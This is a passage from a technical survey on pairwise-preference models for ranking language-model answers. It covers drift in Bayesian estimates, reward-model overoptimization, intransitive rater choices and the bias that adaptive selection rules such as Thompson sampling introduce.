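$$q = \frac{1+\delta}{1+2\delta}$$

An analyst who answers 75% should set δ to 0.5, and one who answers 99% should set it to 1/98. For two options compared only once, the estimated score gap is 1.1 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The rater made the same choice in both cases, so with this little data the value of δ the analyst picks determines the size of the gap. Glickman also describes choosing δ by cross-validation, which tests how well each value predicts comparisons left out of the fit. He warns that very small or lopsided datasets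 may not contain enough information for this.

His second remedy adds a "phantom player" with a fixed score of zero and gives every real option a weighted win and loss against it. These results create a chain of wins between any two options, so all the estimates are finite. An option with no real comparisons stays at exactly zero, however the other scores change. The Dirichlet-Luce model protects unseen options in a similar way, but it fixes their share instead of their score.

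### The same failure in reward models

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, argue that infinite estimates help explain two known problems with reward models. One is overfitting, in which a reward model gets worse at predicting new comparisons after more than one pass through its training data. The other is overoptimization, in which the quality of a language model's answers first rises and then falls as it trains against the reward model, even though the reward model's scores keep rising.

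In one example, options A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, and either result makes the estimated gap between A and C infinite. If C wins, a language model trained on the estimated scores learns to produce C, one of the two worst options, even though the 1,000 other comparisons correctly favor A over B.

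Collecting more data does not help if the imbalance in how often options are shown grows with it. For any number of comparisons above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option case in which training has at least a 9% chance of ending on a wrong option.

Their analysis also suggests why developers had found it best to stop training early, since the infinite gap appears only if training continues. If all scores start out equal, a single training step moves each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. An option that has lost its only comparison barely moves, while one that has won 700 of 1,000 moves 400 times as far.

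They propose a method that softens the data as training goes on. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 for a win. After every pass, the method moves the label part of the way toward the model's own prediction *p*:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,p$$

The scores of frequently compared pairs move toward their true values before the labels have changed much. If a pair is rarely compared, its label reaches one half before the two scores have moved far apart, so they stay nearly equal. In effect, the method ignores comparisons that are too few to be reliable, without an explicit measure of uncertainty.

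In tests on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the new smoothing method kept improving. A language model trained against an ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps, but one trained against a smoothed reward model continued to improve. The questions and answers came from a human-labeled dataset, but a larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the final answers. The tests therefore support the method for simulated raters who follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. They do not show that rare comparisons caused the overfitting, because a neural network's score for one answer also depends on what it learned from others, and a single result need not make that score extreme.

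*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and then retraining the language model. Pooling the comparisons from every round reduced overoptimization more than using only the latest round or a sample from all of them. Making sure that a sample covered every prompt made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from the amount of data, which makes the result weaker evidence that gaps in coverage cause overoptimization.

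### How an option's estimate drifts while it is absent

The Dirichlet-Luce model's protection ends the first time an option appears. Suppose that, starting from a flat prior, B is compared once with A and loses. A then loses *n* times in a row to C, and B never appears again. B's expected share was 0.333 at the start and drops to 0.222 after its loss. It then continues to fall:

| Losses by A to C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Predicted chance that B beats A |
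|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.207 | 0.471 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.158 | 0.741 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.884 | 70% |

This is drift, a change in B's estimate caused by choices between other options. The 100 rounds without B lowered its share by 0.121, slightly more than its one loss did. If B had never appeared, its share would have stayed at 0.333.

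The figures for B have an exact formula. Let *s* be the combined share of A and C, and *v* the part of it that belongs to C. The posterior density is then proportional to

$$\frac{s^2(1-v)\,v^n}{1-sv}$$

Writing 1/(1 − *sv*) as the series 1 + *sv* + (*sv*)² + … and integrating each term gives the normalizing constant:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{(k+3)(n+k+1)(n+k+2)}$$

B's share is 1 − *s*. Averaging *s* multiplies every term by *s*, which changes *k* + 3 to *k* + 4. If *N* is the sum with that change, B's expected share is 1 − *N*/*Z*. That share falls more and more slowly as *n* grows, and is still 0.065 after 1,000 losses by A.

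Lowering B's share because of A's later losses is correct if the model holds. As Gündoğdu (2019) points out in *Sequential Monte Carlo Approach to Inference in Bayesian Choice Models*, the order of the choices does not affect the posterior. Suppose A's 100 losses to C had come first. B's share would have stayed at 0.333 throughout, because B had not yet appeared, and would then have fallen to 0.101 when B lost to A. Losing to a very weak opponent is stronger evidence of weakness than losing to an average one. In the original order, the rater's choices show how weak A is only after B has lost to it.

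The last column of the table shows that the model also allows for some luck. As A's record gets worse, B becomes more likely than A to win a rematch, even though B lost their only meeting. From the first row to the last, B's share falls by half, while A's falls to about one thirtieth.

Under maximum likelihood, if B has been compared only with A and each has won at least once, those results alone determine the estimated gap between their scores. When A's score falls by 2 relative to C's, B's also falls by 2.

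Drift is misleading when the original loss was a fluke. Suppose B is as good as C, and each beats A 99% of the time. B's true share is then about 0.5, but if B loses its one comparison with A, its estimate falls toward 0.1 and below as A keeps losing. Further comparisons of A with C cannot show that B's loss was a fluke, because they contain no new information about B. They only strengthen the evidence that B lost to a poor option. The estimate is right on average across all the cases that could produce this record, but the developer has only one case, and B stays underrated until the rater sees it again.

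The drift comes from pooling, which also lets 300 choices provide some information about all 1,225 pairs. Methods that do not pool avoid it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe counting methods such as the Borda count, which rank options from their observed results without using indirect comparisons. An option's win rate cannot change while the option is not being shown. But a win rate depends on which opponents the option faced, and this is a serious weakness when an adaptive rule picks those opponents.

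### Does Thompson sampling give such options a second chance?

Çapan and colleagues acknowledge the drift and call it a side effect of their model's assumptions. They argue that Thompson sampling addresses it by ensuring that underrepresented options appear again and get a "second chance."

The three-option example partly supports this. B ranks in the top two in about 48% of draws after its loss to A, and in about 77% after A has lost 100 times to C, because B then usually ranks above A. A rule that shows two of the three options would therefore show B again almost at once. However, B's chance of ranking first in a draw falls from 33% at the start to 16% after its loss and about 2% after A's 100 losses. B is shown again mainly because the rule fills two places from just three options.

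Çapan and colleagues illustrate their claim with five options, numbered from best to worst. A simulated user first sees options 1 and 5 ten times and always picks option 1. The user then sees options 2 and 5 once and picks option 5, even though option 2 is better. This is the drift example with *n* = 10 and two unseen options added. With a flat prior, the three options that have appeared hold 60% of the total share between them, so option 2's estimate is 0.6 × 0.158, or about 0.095. The unseen options 3 and 4 stay at 0.2 each, so they rank above option 2 even though both are worse.

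A rule that always shows the options with the highest estimates would next pair option 1 with option 3 or 4. It would return to option 2 only if the estimates for options 3 and 4 both fell below option 2's. Thompson sampling can show option 2 at any time, and Çapan and colleagues report that it corrected the estimate. One upset among five options is a mild test, though, because the highest-estimate rule soon runs out of other options to show.

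The workshop paper *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2019) tests the idea in three longer simulations. Each runs for 10,000 rounds and shows two of five options per round. Thompson sampling picks the two options, using either the Dirichlet-Luce model or the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which ignores which options were shown.

The system promotes option 3, the middle one, by including it in every presentation. The Dirichlet-multinomial model overestimates this option, but the Dirichlet-Luce model does not. The Dirichlet-multinomial model only counts wins. If all five options were equally good, the promoted option would win half of all rounds, so this model would give it a share of about 0.5 instead of 0.2.

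In the censorship simulation, the first 100 choices are all between options 4 and 5, the two worst, while the other three are hidden. The Dirichlet-Luce model keeps the hidden options at their prior shares, and the selection rule eventually learns to show the best two. The Dirichlet-multinomial model keeps overestimating the options shown early. Its random draws don't correct this error, because if the first 100 choices split 60 to 40, the chance that they would select any hidden option in the next 10,000 rounds is below one in ten million.

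These two simulations mostly test the invariance result, which Çapan and colleagues had already proved. The claim about second chances depends more on the third simulation, which they call "unfair comparisons". Its first 100 choices are all between options 1 and 2, the two best. Option 2 loses most of them, and because the pair holds only 40% of the total share, its estimate drops below those of the three unseen options. If it won a third of the choices, for example, its share would be about 0.13, compared with 0.2 for each unseen option. By the end of the run, the model correctly ranks option 2 above options 3, 4 and 5.

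The correction is real, but the test makes it easy. Option 2 belongs in the top two and the rule shows two options, so any rule that works must end up showing it. That isn't true of the answer ranked 37th out of fifty. If an unlucky loss lowers its estimated rank to 45th, keeping regret low does little to make the rule show it again and correct the estimate. The mistake would matter to a developer publishing a full ranking, but not to one who only wants the best answer.

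The runs are also long for so few options. Over 10,000 rounds, each of the five options appears 4,000 times on average, compared with about 12 times for each of the developer's fifty answers. The paper reports estimates only after the first 100 choices and at the end, so it does not show how quickly the early mistake is corrected. It also does not test uniform sampling, which would show every pair about 1,000 times in a run of this length and would correct the mistake too.

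The simulated users all choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model assumes. Their tastes never change, they always pick something, and the order of the options on the screen does not affect them. Çapan, Bozal and their colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and suggest repeating the experiments with many users and real data. Real raters could make drift worse, because drift happens when the model uses results from one pair to estimate another. If people do not choose as the model predicts, A's losses to C may be weak evidence about B, but they will still lower B's estimate.

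## When raters' choices do not fit the model

Even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, drift can leave an option underrated for a long time, but showing the option again will eventually correct the estimate. When raters do not follow the model, the estimates settle on values that depend on which pairs the selection rule showed, and collecting more data with the same mix of pairs does not remove this dependence.

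Suppose option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3, and option 3 beats option 1, each 70% of the time. No set of strengths can describe this cycle. If a rule shows only the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the model fits both perfectly, with a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for each. It adds the two gaps and predicts that option 1 beats option 3 84.5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. After 10,000 choices, the model's 95% range for that prediction is 83% to 86%, and more data from the same two pairs would narrow the range without moving it toward 30%.

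Other mixes of the three pairs lead to other answers. The table shows where the fit ends up with unlimited data from the same raters:

| Share of {1, 2} | Share of {2, 3} | Share of {1, 3} | Fitted order | Predicted chance that 1 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1, 2, 3 | 84.5% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 1, 2, 3 | 71% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | three-way tie | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 2, 3, 1 | 39% |
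| 0% | 50% | 50% | 2, 3, 1 | 30% |

The last row gets this prediction right only by giving option 1 a 16% chance of beating option 2, when the true figure is 70%.

### The closest fit to the pairs on show

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result behind this table. Let *p* be the true probability that option *i* beats option *j*, *q* the model's probability, and *w* the share of presentations that contain the pair. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the scores that minimize

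$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The result is called a projection because it is the closest Bradley-Terry-Luce model to the truth. Closeness depends on the weights *w*, and a pair that never appears has a weight of zero, so the large error on {1, 3} in the first row of the table does not count against the fit.

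If the raters follow the model, some set of scores makes every divergence zero, and the weights don't affect which scores fit best as long as the pairs link all the options. When the raters don't follow it, an adaptive rule partly determines which scores the fit approaches, because earlier choices affect the weights. Two runs with the same raters could then settle on different scores.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated choices. When the choices followed the model, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they did not, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, even though the fitted scores kept getting closer to the projection.

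The mix of pairs compared can also affect what a fine-tuned language model learns. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) applies it to three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, using a model too simple to represent every ranking. The misfit here therefore comes from the trained model rather than the raters. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the trained model favored the second answer, which is the best, with a probability of 0.48. With 50 comparisons of the first and third answers and only 5 of each other pair, the best answer became the least likely, at 0.21.

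Uniform sampling at least gives the fitted scores a clear meaning. When both options in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the scores rank options by their average win rate against opponents from that distribution, a fact used in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). This generally no longer holds when an adaptive rule picks particular pairings.

The size of the score gaps is harder to interpret, even under uniform sampling. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split the log-odds for every pair into a part that differences in scores can explain and a part that runs in cycles. They note that win-or-lose data may not recover the first part, even when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 95% of the time, option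 2 beats option 3 60% of the time, and option 3 beats option 1 60% of the time. The first part puts option 1 ahead of option 2 by 1.69, but the Bradley-Terry-Luce fit to evenly sampled pairs gives a gap of 0.99.

### How common cycles are

Developers often use language models as raters, and several studies have looked for cycles in their choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, comparing city populations and comparing the half-lives of isotopes.

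The researchers tested a condition that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model implies. If option 1 usually beats option 2 and option 2 usually beats option 3, then option 1 should beat option 3 at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. All the language models violated this condition on all the tasks by more than chance could explain, even with the question wording and item order fixed. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Many violations are milder, with option 1 still beating option 3 at least half the time but less often than the condition requires.

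Cycles are less common when the rater is more capable, at least in the one comparison available. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older models judge answers from sets of three language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, and GPT-4-Turbo's on 4% to 8%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. That higher rate is a concern for adaptive rules, which concentrate on close contests between the leading options.

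When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, however, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked. They also tested an adaptive tournament that matches a new model with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs about five opponents instead of 19, and it performed almost as well as matching every model with every other. Adaptive selection can therefore do little harm when the options are whole language models and the cycles mostly cancel out across instructions, but a developer comparing fifty answers to a single question has no instructions to average over.

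### Cyclic choices and the Dirichlet-Luce posterior

Çapan and colleagues point out that the Dirichlet-Luce posterior treats cycles as draws, because it uses only win counts and presentation counts. Suppose a rater sees each pair from a set of three options twice. Every option wins twice whether the rater follows the same cycle both times or splits each pair one to one, so the posterior is identical. Further choices of either kind narrow it around equal strengths.

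That is a sensible conclusion when the cycle is evenly balanced and no option is best. It is less helpful in the earlier four-option test, where option 1 wins 60% of the time and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. In that test, the Dirichlet-Luce rule had lower average regret than double Thompson sampling, but its regret varied more.

The fitted ranking depends on which pairs are shown, so a run can go wrong if early bad luck makes the rule stop showing an option. Under uniform sampling, option 1 wins 60% of its comparisons and each of the others wins 47%, so option 1 correctly comes first. Suppose the rule stops showing option 4 and shows the remaining three pairs equally often. Option 2 then wins 65% of its comparisons, because it still meets option 3, which it nearly always beats, but no longer meets option 4, which nearly always beats it. The fit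 now puts option 2 first and gives option 1 only a 46% chance of beating it.

The rule can recover from this because, as it narrows its choice to options 1 and 2, their direct comparisons dominate the fit and option 1 regains the lead. The time this takes varies by chance, which could explain some of the variation in regret. Double Thompson sampling avoids this mistake because option 2's wins over option 3 do not affect its estimate of how option 2 does against option 1. It still had higher average regret, which suggests that the benefit of pooling can outweigh the harm from a wrong model, although one simulation with four options is weak evidence.

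### Similar options and decoys

When raters see three or more options, their choices can also depart from the model because adding an option changes the balance between the others. Under a similarity effect, a new option takes more choices from the options it resembles than from the rest. Under an attraction effect, adding an inferior version of an option makes the original look better and raises its share.

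The earlier pet example shows a similarity effect, because "feline" takes choices only from "cat." If half of people prefer dogs and the rest split evenly between the two words for cats, a model fitted to choices among all three predicts that "dog" would beat "cat" 67% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. The estimates therefore depend on how often near-copies appear together.

An adaptive rule that shows the top few options could make this worse, because a language model's best answers to a question may well resemble each other. It should reduce attraction effects, since it soon stops showing clearly inferior options.

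*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured such effects in Jev, a model that chooses among options supplied by its user. The task was to match customers' questions to the right label. Adding a third label changed Jev's top choice on 5% to 6% of banking questions for most kinds of label, and on 15% when the new label was a clone of an existing one. On contested questions, the figures were 14% to 16% and 31%, respectively. A label similar to the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer, consistent with a similarity effect, and the results ruled out an attraction effect in the main test. Overall accuracy barely changed. These questions have correct answers, so the size of the effect may differ for matters of taste.

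Near-copies can also distort results from pairwise comparisons. In the three-option cycle, uniform sampling gives a three-way tie. If the developer adds an exact copy of option 3 and still samples pairs uniformly, option 2 wins 57% of its comparisons, option 3 wins 50% and option 1 wins 43%. Adding the copy has the same effect as showing option 3 more often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes requiring that the learned reward function stay the same when a copy is added.

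### Raters who disagree

Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three options 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with two thirds of the vote. If raters' scores differ, their pooled choices will usually not follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, even if each rater follows it exactly.

In an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, nine in ten raters give answers A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 5, and the rest give them 0, 5 and 0. When the developer pools their choices, C beats A 93% of the time and B 89% of the time, while A beats B 66% of the time. An adaptive rule soon identifies C as the best answer, and from then on it mostly compares A and B with C and hardly ever with each other.

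On average, raters give A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.5. But if the data contain only comparisons with C, the fit ranks B above A, because B's few supporters strongly prefer it to C. It predicts that A would beat B 38% of the time. A developer who only wants the best answer still gets C. The error matters if the scores are used to train a language model that can rarely produce anything like C, because training then pushes the model toward B.

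Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit in the worst case if the rule can choose pairings freely. The best language model available under the same training limits may be worth any number of times more to the average user than one trained on the fitted rewards. The proof does not show how large the loss is in practice. They warn that Chatbot Arena's extra sampling of new and highly ranked models could affect its rankings for the same reason. Reweighting the votes toward a uniform mix, as Chiang and colleagues do, addresses much of this concern, provided every pair has enough votes.

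There is some direct evidence that pooled raters need more than one set of scores. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry-Luce models to human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas and found the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common orderings. The language models ranged from 1 to nearly 5 on the same task. These orderings need not represent different values, since one language model's judgments of half-lives, which are matters of fact, required the equivalent of 4.5.

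Separating groups of raters may take more than paired comparisons. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to learn how preferences are distributed among raters of unknown types. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four orderings from simulated pairs, but they assumed a specific kind of mixture and had repeated comparisons of many pairs. An adaptive rule that leaves most pairs untested would make this much harder. The analyst must also decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues list possible targets, including an average over all raters, separate scores for subgroups and scores for each rater.

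### Estimating every pair separately

One response to these problems is to drop the shared scores and estimate a separate probability for each pair, as double Thompson sampling does. Showing a pair more often then makes its estimate more precise without changing the value the estimate approaches, as long as the raters' behavior and the mix of raters stay the same.

The drawback is the number of quantities to learn. *K* options form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so fifty answers have 1,225 pair probabilities, compared with 49 free scores in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If the developer collects 300 choices on pairs drawn uniformly at random, about 78% of the pairs will receive none. Estimating every probability with a standard error of at most 10 percentage points could take 25 choices per pair, or more than 30,000 in total. Estimating context effects would require still more choices, since fifty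 answers form 19,600 sets of three.

A table of pair probabilities also does not determine which option is best when preferences form a cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the even three-way cycle, this mix gives each option a probability of one third. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for the average user, however often each pair appears. With limited data, the guarantee weakens as the rarest option becomes rarer, so each option still needs to appear often enough.

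Other models use more numbers than one score per answer but fewer than one probability per pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which gives every answer a short list of numbers and calculates the result of a comparison from the two answers' lists. For example, three answers placed at equal distances around a circle can each beat the next. With four numbers per answer, fifty answers need 200 numbers instead of 1,225. This saving again comes from pooling, so predictions for untested pairs are still only as good as the model's assumptions.

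Researchers can also keep the simple scores but define them independently of the selection rule. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) targets the closest Bradley-Terry-Luce model across all pairs and adds a correction for misfit. The scores then have a fixed meaning, although they still cannot represent a cycle.

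## Why adaptive selection biases estimates and overstates their certainty

Adaptive selection can distort an estimate even when raters follow the preference model exactly, because early results determine how much more data each option gets. This error is called adaptive bias, and it can occur with just three equally good answers.

Suppose A meets B, and the winner meets C. Every comparison is a fair coin toss, so each answer's true win rate is 0.5. Half the time, A loses to B and finishes with no wins from one comparison. Otherwise it goes on to meet C and finishes with either two wins from two or one win from two. Its expected win rate is

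$$\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.375$$

An unlucky loss ends A's record, so no later result can dilute it. A lucky win leads to another comparison, which on average pulls A's win rate back toward 0.5. The same is true of B. C always gets exactly one comparison, and its expected win rate is 0.5.

The individual comparisons are fair. If the developer repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of three answers, the answers in A's position would win about 750 of 1,500 comparisons, or half. The bias comes from converting each record to a win rate and averaging the rates, which counts a record of one comparison as much as a record of two. A developer with only one record for each answer cannot remove the bias by pooling comparisons across records.

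Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula. If *n* is the number of tests an option receives and $\hat\mu$ is its average result, then

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu, n)}{E[n]}$$

In the example, A gets 1.5 comparisons on average, and the covariance between its win rate and its number of comparisons is 0.1875, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. Under uniform sampling, an option's results don't affect how often it appears, so the covariance and the bias are both zero.

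### Why the bias is usually downward

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this underestimation is widespread among options that return results one at a time. Their theorem places two conditions on the selection rule:

- **Exploit.** If the rule would test an option given its average result so far, it would also test that option if the average were higher and everything else were the same.
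- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the rule passes over an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. (Despite the similar name, this is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is an assumption about raters.)

Under these conditions, every option's expected average at any round fixed in advance is at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the option's own results never affect how often the rule tests it. With only two options, the Exploit condition is enough. Thompson sampling meets both conditions under common models, including yes-or-no results with a Beta prior.

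A three-round case shows the size of the effect. Two options succeed with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂. The rule tests each once, then gives the third test to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. Option 1 therefore misses a second test only if it fails and option 2 succeeds. Averaging over the possible results gives

$$\text{bias}_1 = -\tfrac12\, m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2, \qquad \text{bias}_2 = -\tfrac12\, m_2(1-m_2)(1-m_1)$$

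If both options succeed half the time, each has a bias of about −0.06. The better option can have the larger bias. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the biases are −0.036 for the better option and −0.008 for the worse one, because option 2 rarely gets the third test whatever its first result. (Nie and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for success rates near one, but their formulas give this one.)

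They also simulated Thompson sampling with five options whose true averages ranged from 0.25 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. The table shows how many of the five estimates were too low after 100 rounds, across 10,000 runs. The last row shows what would happen if each estimate independently had an even chance of being too low:

| Number of estimates that were too low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
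|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 8% | 24% | 34% | 26% | 7% |
| Independent even chances | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |

At least three estimates were too low in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low. In shorter runs with the same options, the bias was −0.23 after 60 rounds and −0.11 after 80. These biases are substantial compared with the 0.25 difference between the best two options.

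In practice, some options are underestimated more than others, which distorts the gaps between them. Nie and colleagues also tested lil'UCB, a rule that picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. The best option's bias soon vanished because the rule kept testing it, but the others could remain underestimated for a long time, exaggerating the best option's lead.

### Stopping early and picking the winner

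The theorem applies when the option and the round are both fixed in advance. In practice, a developer may stop once the winner looks clear and then report the winner's score. Shin and colleagues prove that either choice alone biases estimates upward.

Suppose a test alternates between two options and stops at option 1's first success. If option 1's true success rate is 0.5, its expected success rate in the data is 0.69, because the test always stops just after a success.

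Picking the winner has a similar effect even under uniform sampling. If fifty answers are equally good and each has 12 comparisons, the highest observed win rate will average about 81%. The developer would probably report that answer as the best, although its true win rate is 50%.

Both biases are present in the example with A, B and C. The answer that wins the last comparison has never lost, so its observed win rate is always 100%. But the observed win rate of A averages 37.5% across runs, as does that of B. These figures are consistent because the winner varies from run to run.

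Which effect dominates depends on the procedure. The full version of lil'UCB stops when one option has been tested many more times than all the others combined, and it reports that option as the best. Shin and colleagues prove that its estimate for that option is always biased upward. They leave open whether the same is true of other methods for finding the best option, among which they list Russo's top-two Thompson sampling.

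More data usually removes the bias, but only if the rule keeps returning to the option. A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), proves that an option's average result approaches its true value if its number of tests grows without limit. It is not enough for the number to grow on average across runs. In the paper's counterexample, a rule tests option 1 once and abandons it forever if the result is unusually extreme, which might happen in 5% of runs. The average number of tests across all runs keeps rising, but in that 5% the estimate stays at the extreme first result.

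### What changes when the results are comparisons

These theorems assume that each result belongs to one option. But a rater's choice between A and B is a win for one and a loss for the other, and in a pooled model it also changes what earlier results imply about C. A's record can therefore affect which of the other options the rule shows, and this violates the second of Nie and colleagues' conditions.

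The conclusion that every option is underestimated cannot hold for Bradley-Terry-Luce scores that are set to sum to zero, because underestimating some options means overestimating others.

The example with three equal answers shows where the error goes. For simplicity, suppose the analyst fits each win as a gap of one point and makes the three scores sum to zero:

| Second comparison | Score of first winner | Score of first loser | Score of C |
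|---|---|---|---|
| First winner beats C | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| C beats first winner | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

A is equally likely to be the first winner or the first loser, so its expected score is −0.17, and B's is the same. C's expected score is 0.33, even though all three true scores are zero. C's win rate is unbiased, but its score is too high because its opponent has always just won, which makes the opponent look stronger than it is. C's score therefore rises too much when it wins and falls too little when it loses.

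An answer added late and compared with the current leader could benefit in the same way. Here the effect comes from chance, because the answers are equally good and the raters' choices follow the model.

Keeping a separate estimate for each pair, as double Thompson sampling does, brings the problem closer to the one in Nie and colleagues' theorem. But the direction of the bias depends on which option's chance of winning is being estimated. If a challenger does badly against the leader, the rule tends to stop showing that pair, so any bad luck in the challenger's results tends to go uncorrected. The data then probably understate the challenger's chance of winning, and so must overstate the leader's by the same amount. The theorem does not establish that this happens, because the rule also uses the challenger's results against other options.

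### How the bias compares with random error

The theorems on the direction of the bias do not show whether it is large enough to matter. Wang, Chen and Lu calculated its size for a family of selection rules that includes UCB1 in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (August 2026). At round *t*, UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to each option's average result, where *n* is the number of times it has tested that option, and then tests the option with the highest total.

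Suppose the noise in each result has standard deviation σ and *m* options tie for best. In a long run of *T* rounds, the bias of a tied option is approximately

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard error}} \approx -\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln T}}\left(1-\frac1m\right)$$

For an inferior option, the formula is the same without the last factor. If one option is uniquely best, *m* is 1 and the formula gives zero bias for that option. Its actual bias is tiny, because the rule tests it almost all the time regardless of its recent results.

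Wang and colleagues emphasize how the bias in an option's estimate changes with *n*, the number of times the option is tested. An inferior option's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and its standard error in proportion to 1/√*n*. After enough tests, the bias is much smaller than the standard error, and the main problem is that the option has so little data. A tied option's bias stays close to its standard error, because the ratio of bias to standard error falls only with the square root of a logarithm.

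This contrast can mislead, because an inferior option accumulates tests so slowly. The table applies the formulas to three options tied for best and one that is worse by 1 point, with σ equal to 0.99. The figures are rough, since the formulas describe long runs:

| Option | Rounds | Tests of this option | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior | 1,000 | 14 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Inferior | 1,000,000 | 28 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
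| Tied for best | 1,000 | 329 | 0.055 | −0.019 |
| Tied for best | 1,000,000 | 333,324 | 0.0017 | −0.0004 |

At the same point in the run, bias is larger relative to standard error for the inferior option than for the tied option. Random error is still the greater problem for the inferior option, because its standard error is about twice its bias after 1,000 rounds and more than two and a half times its bias after a million.

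The bias of a tied option matters most for one-sided conclusions, such as a claim that an answer falls below some standard. Wang and colleagues consider a test that should wrongly reach such a conclusion 5% of the time. Their approximation gives an error rate of 6.8% for one of three tied options after 1,000 rounds, and extending the test to 10,000 rounds barely lowers that rate.

In a two-sided test, the errors on the two sides nearly cancel. Under the same conditions, an ordinary 95% range should still contain the true value about 95% of the time, but the true value lies above the range in about 3.5% of runs and below it in about 1.5%.

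More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. Within this family of rules, halving the bias relative to the standard error requires about four times as much regret.

Thompson sampling is not covered by the theorem because its choices depend on random draws. The proof also requires the number of tests to be nearly predictable in long runs, which may not hold under Thompson sampling.

### When Thompson sampling makes ordinary intervals too narrow

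A selection rule is stable if, in long runs, the number of times it tests each option settles close to a value that could be calculated in advance from the options' true qualities. Lai and Wei introduced this property in 1982, and Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) explain why confidence intervals depend on it in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that an option's error, measured in standard errors, follows a normal distribution. That error is a sum of random noise divided by the square root of the number of tests. It behaves as it would in a standard experiment if the number of tests is nearly fixed, but if the noise strongly affects how many tests an option gets, the noise in short records differs systematically from the noise in long ones, and the error may not be normally distributed.

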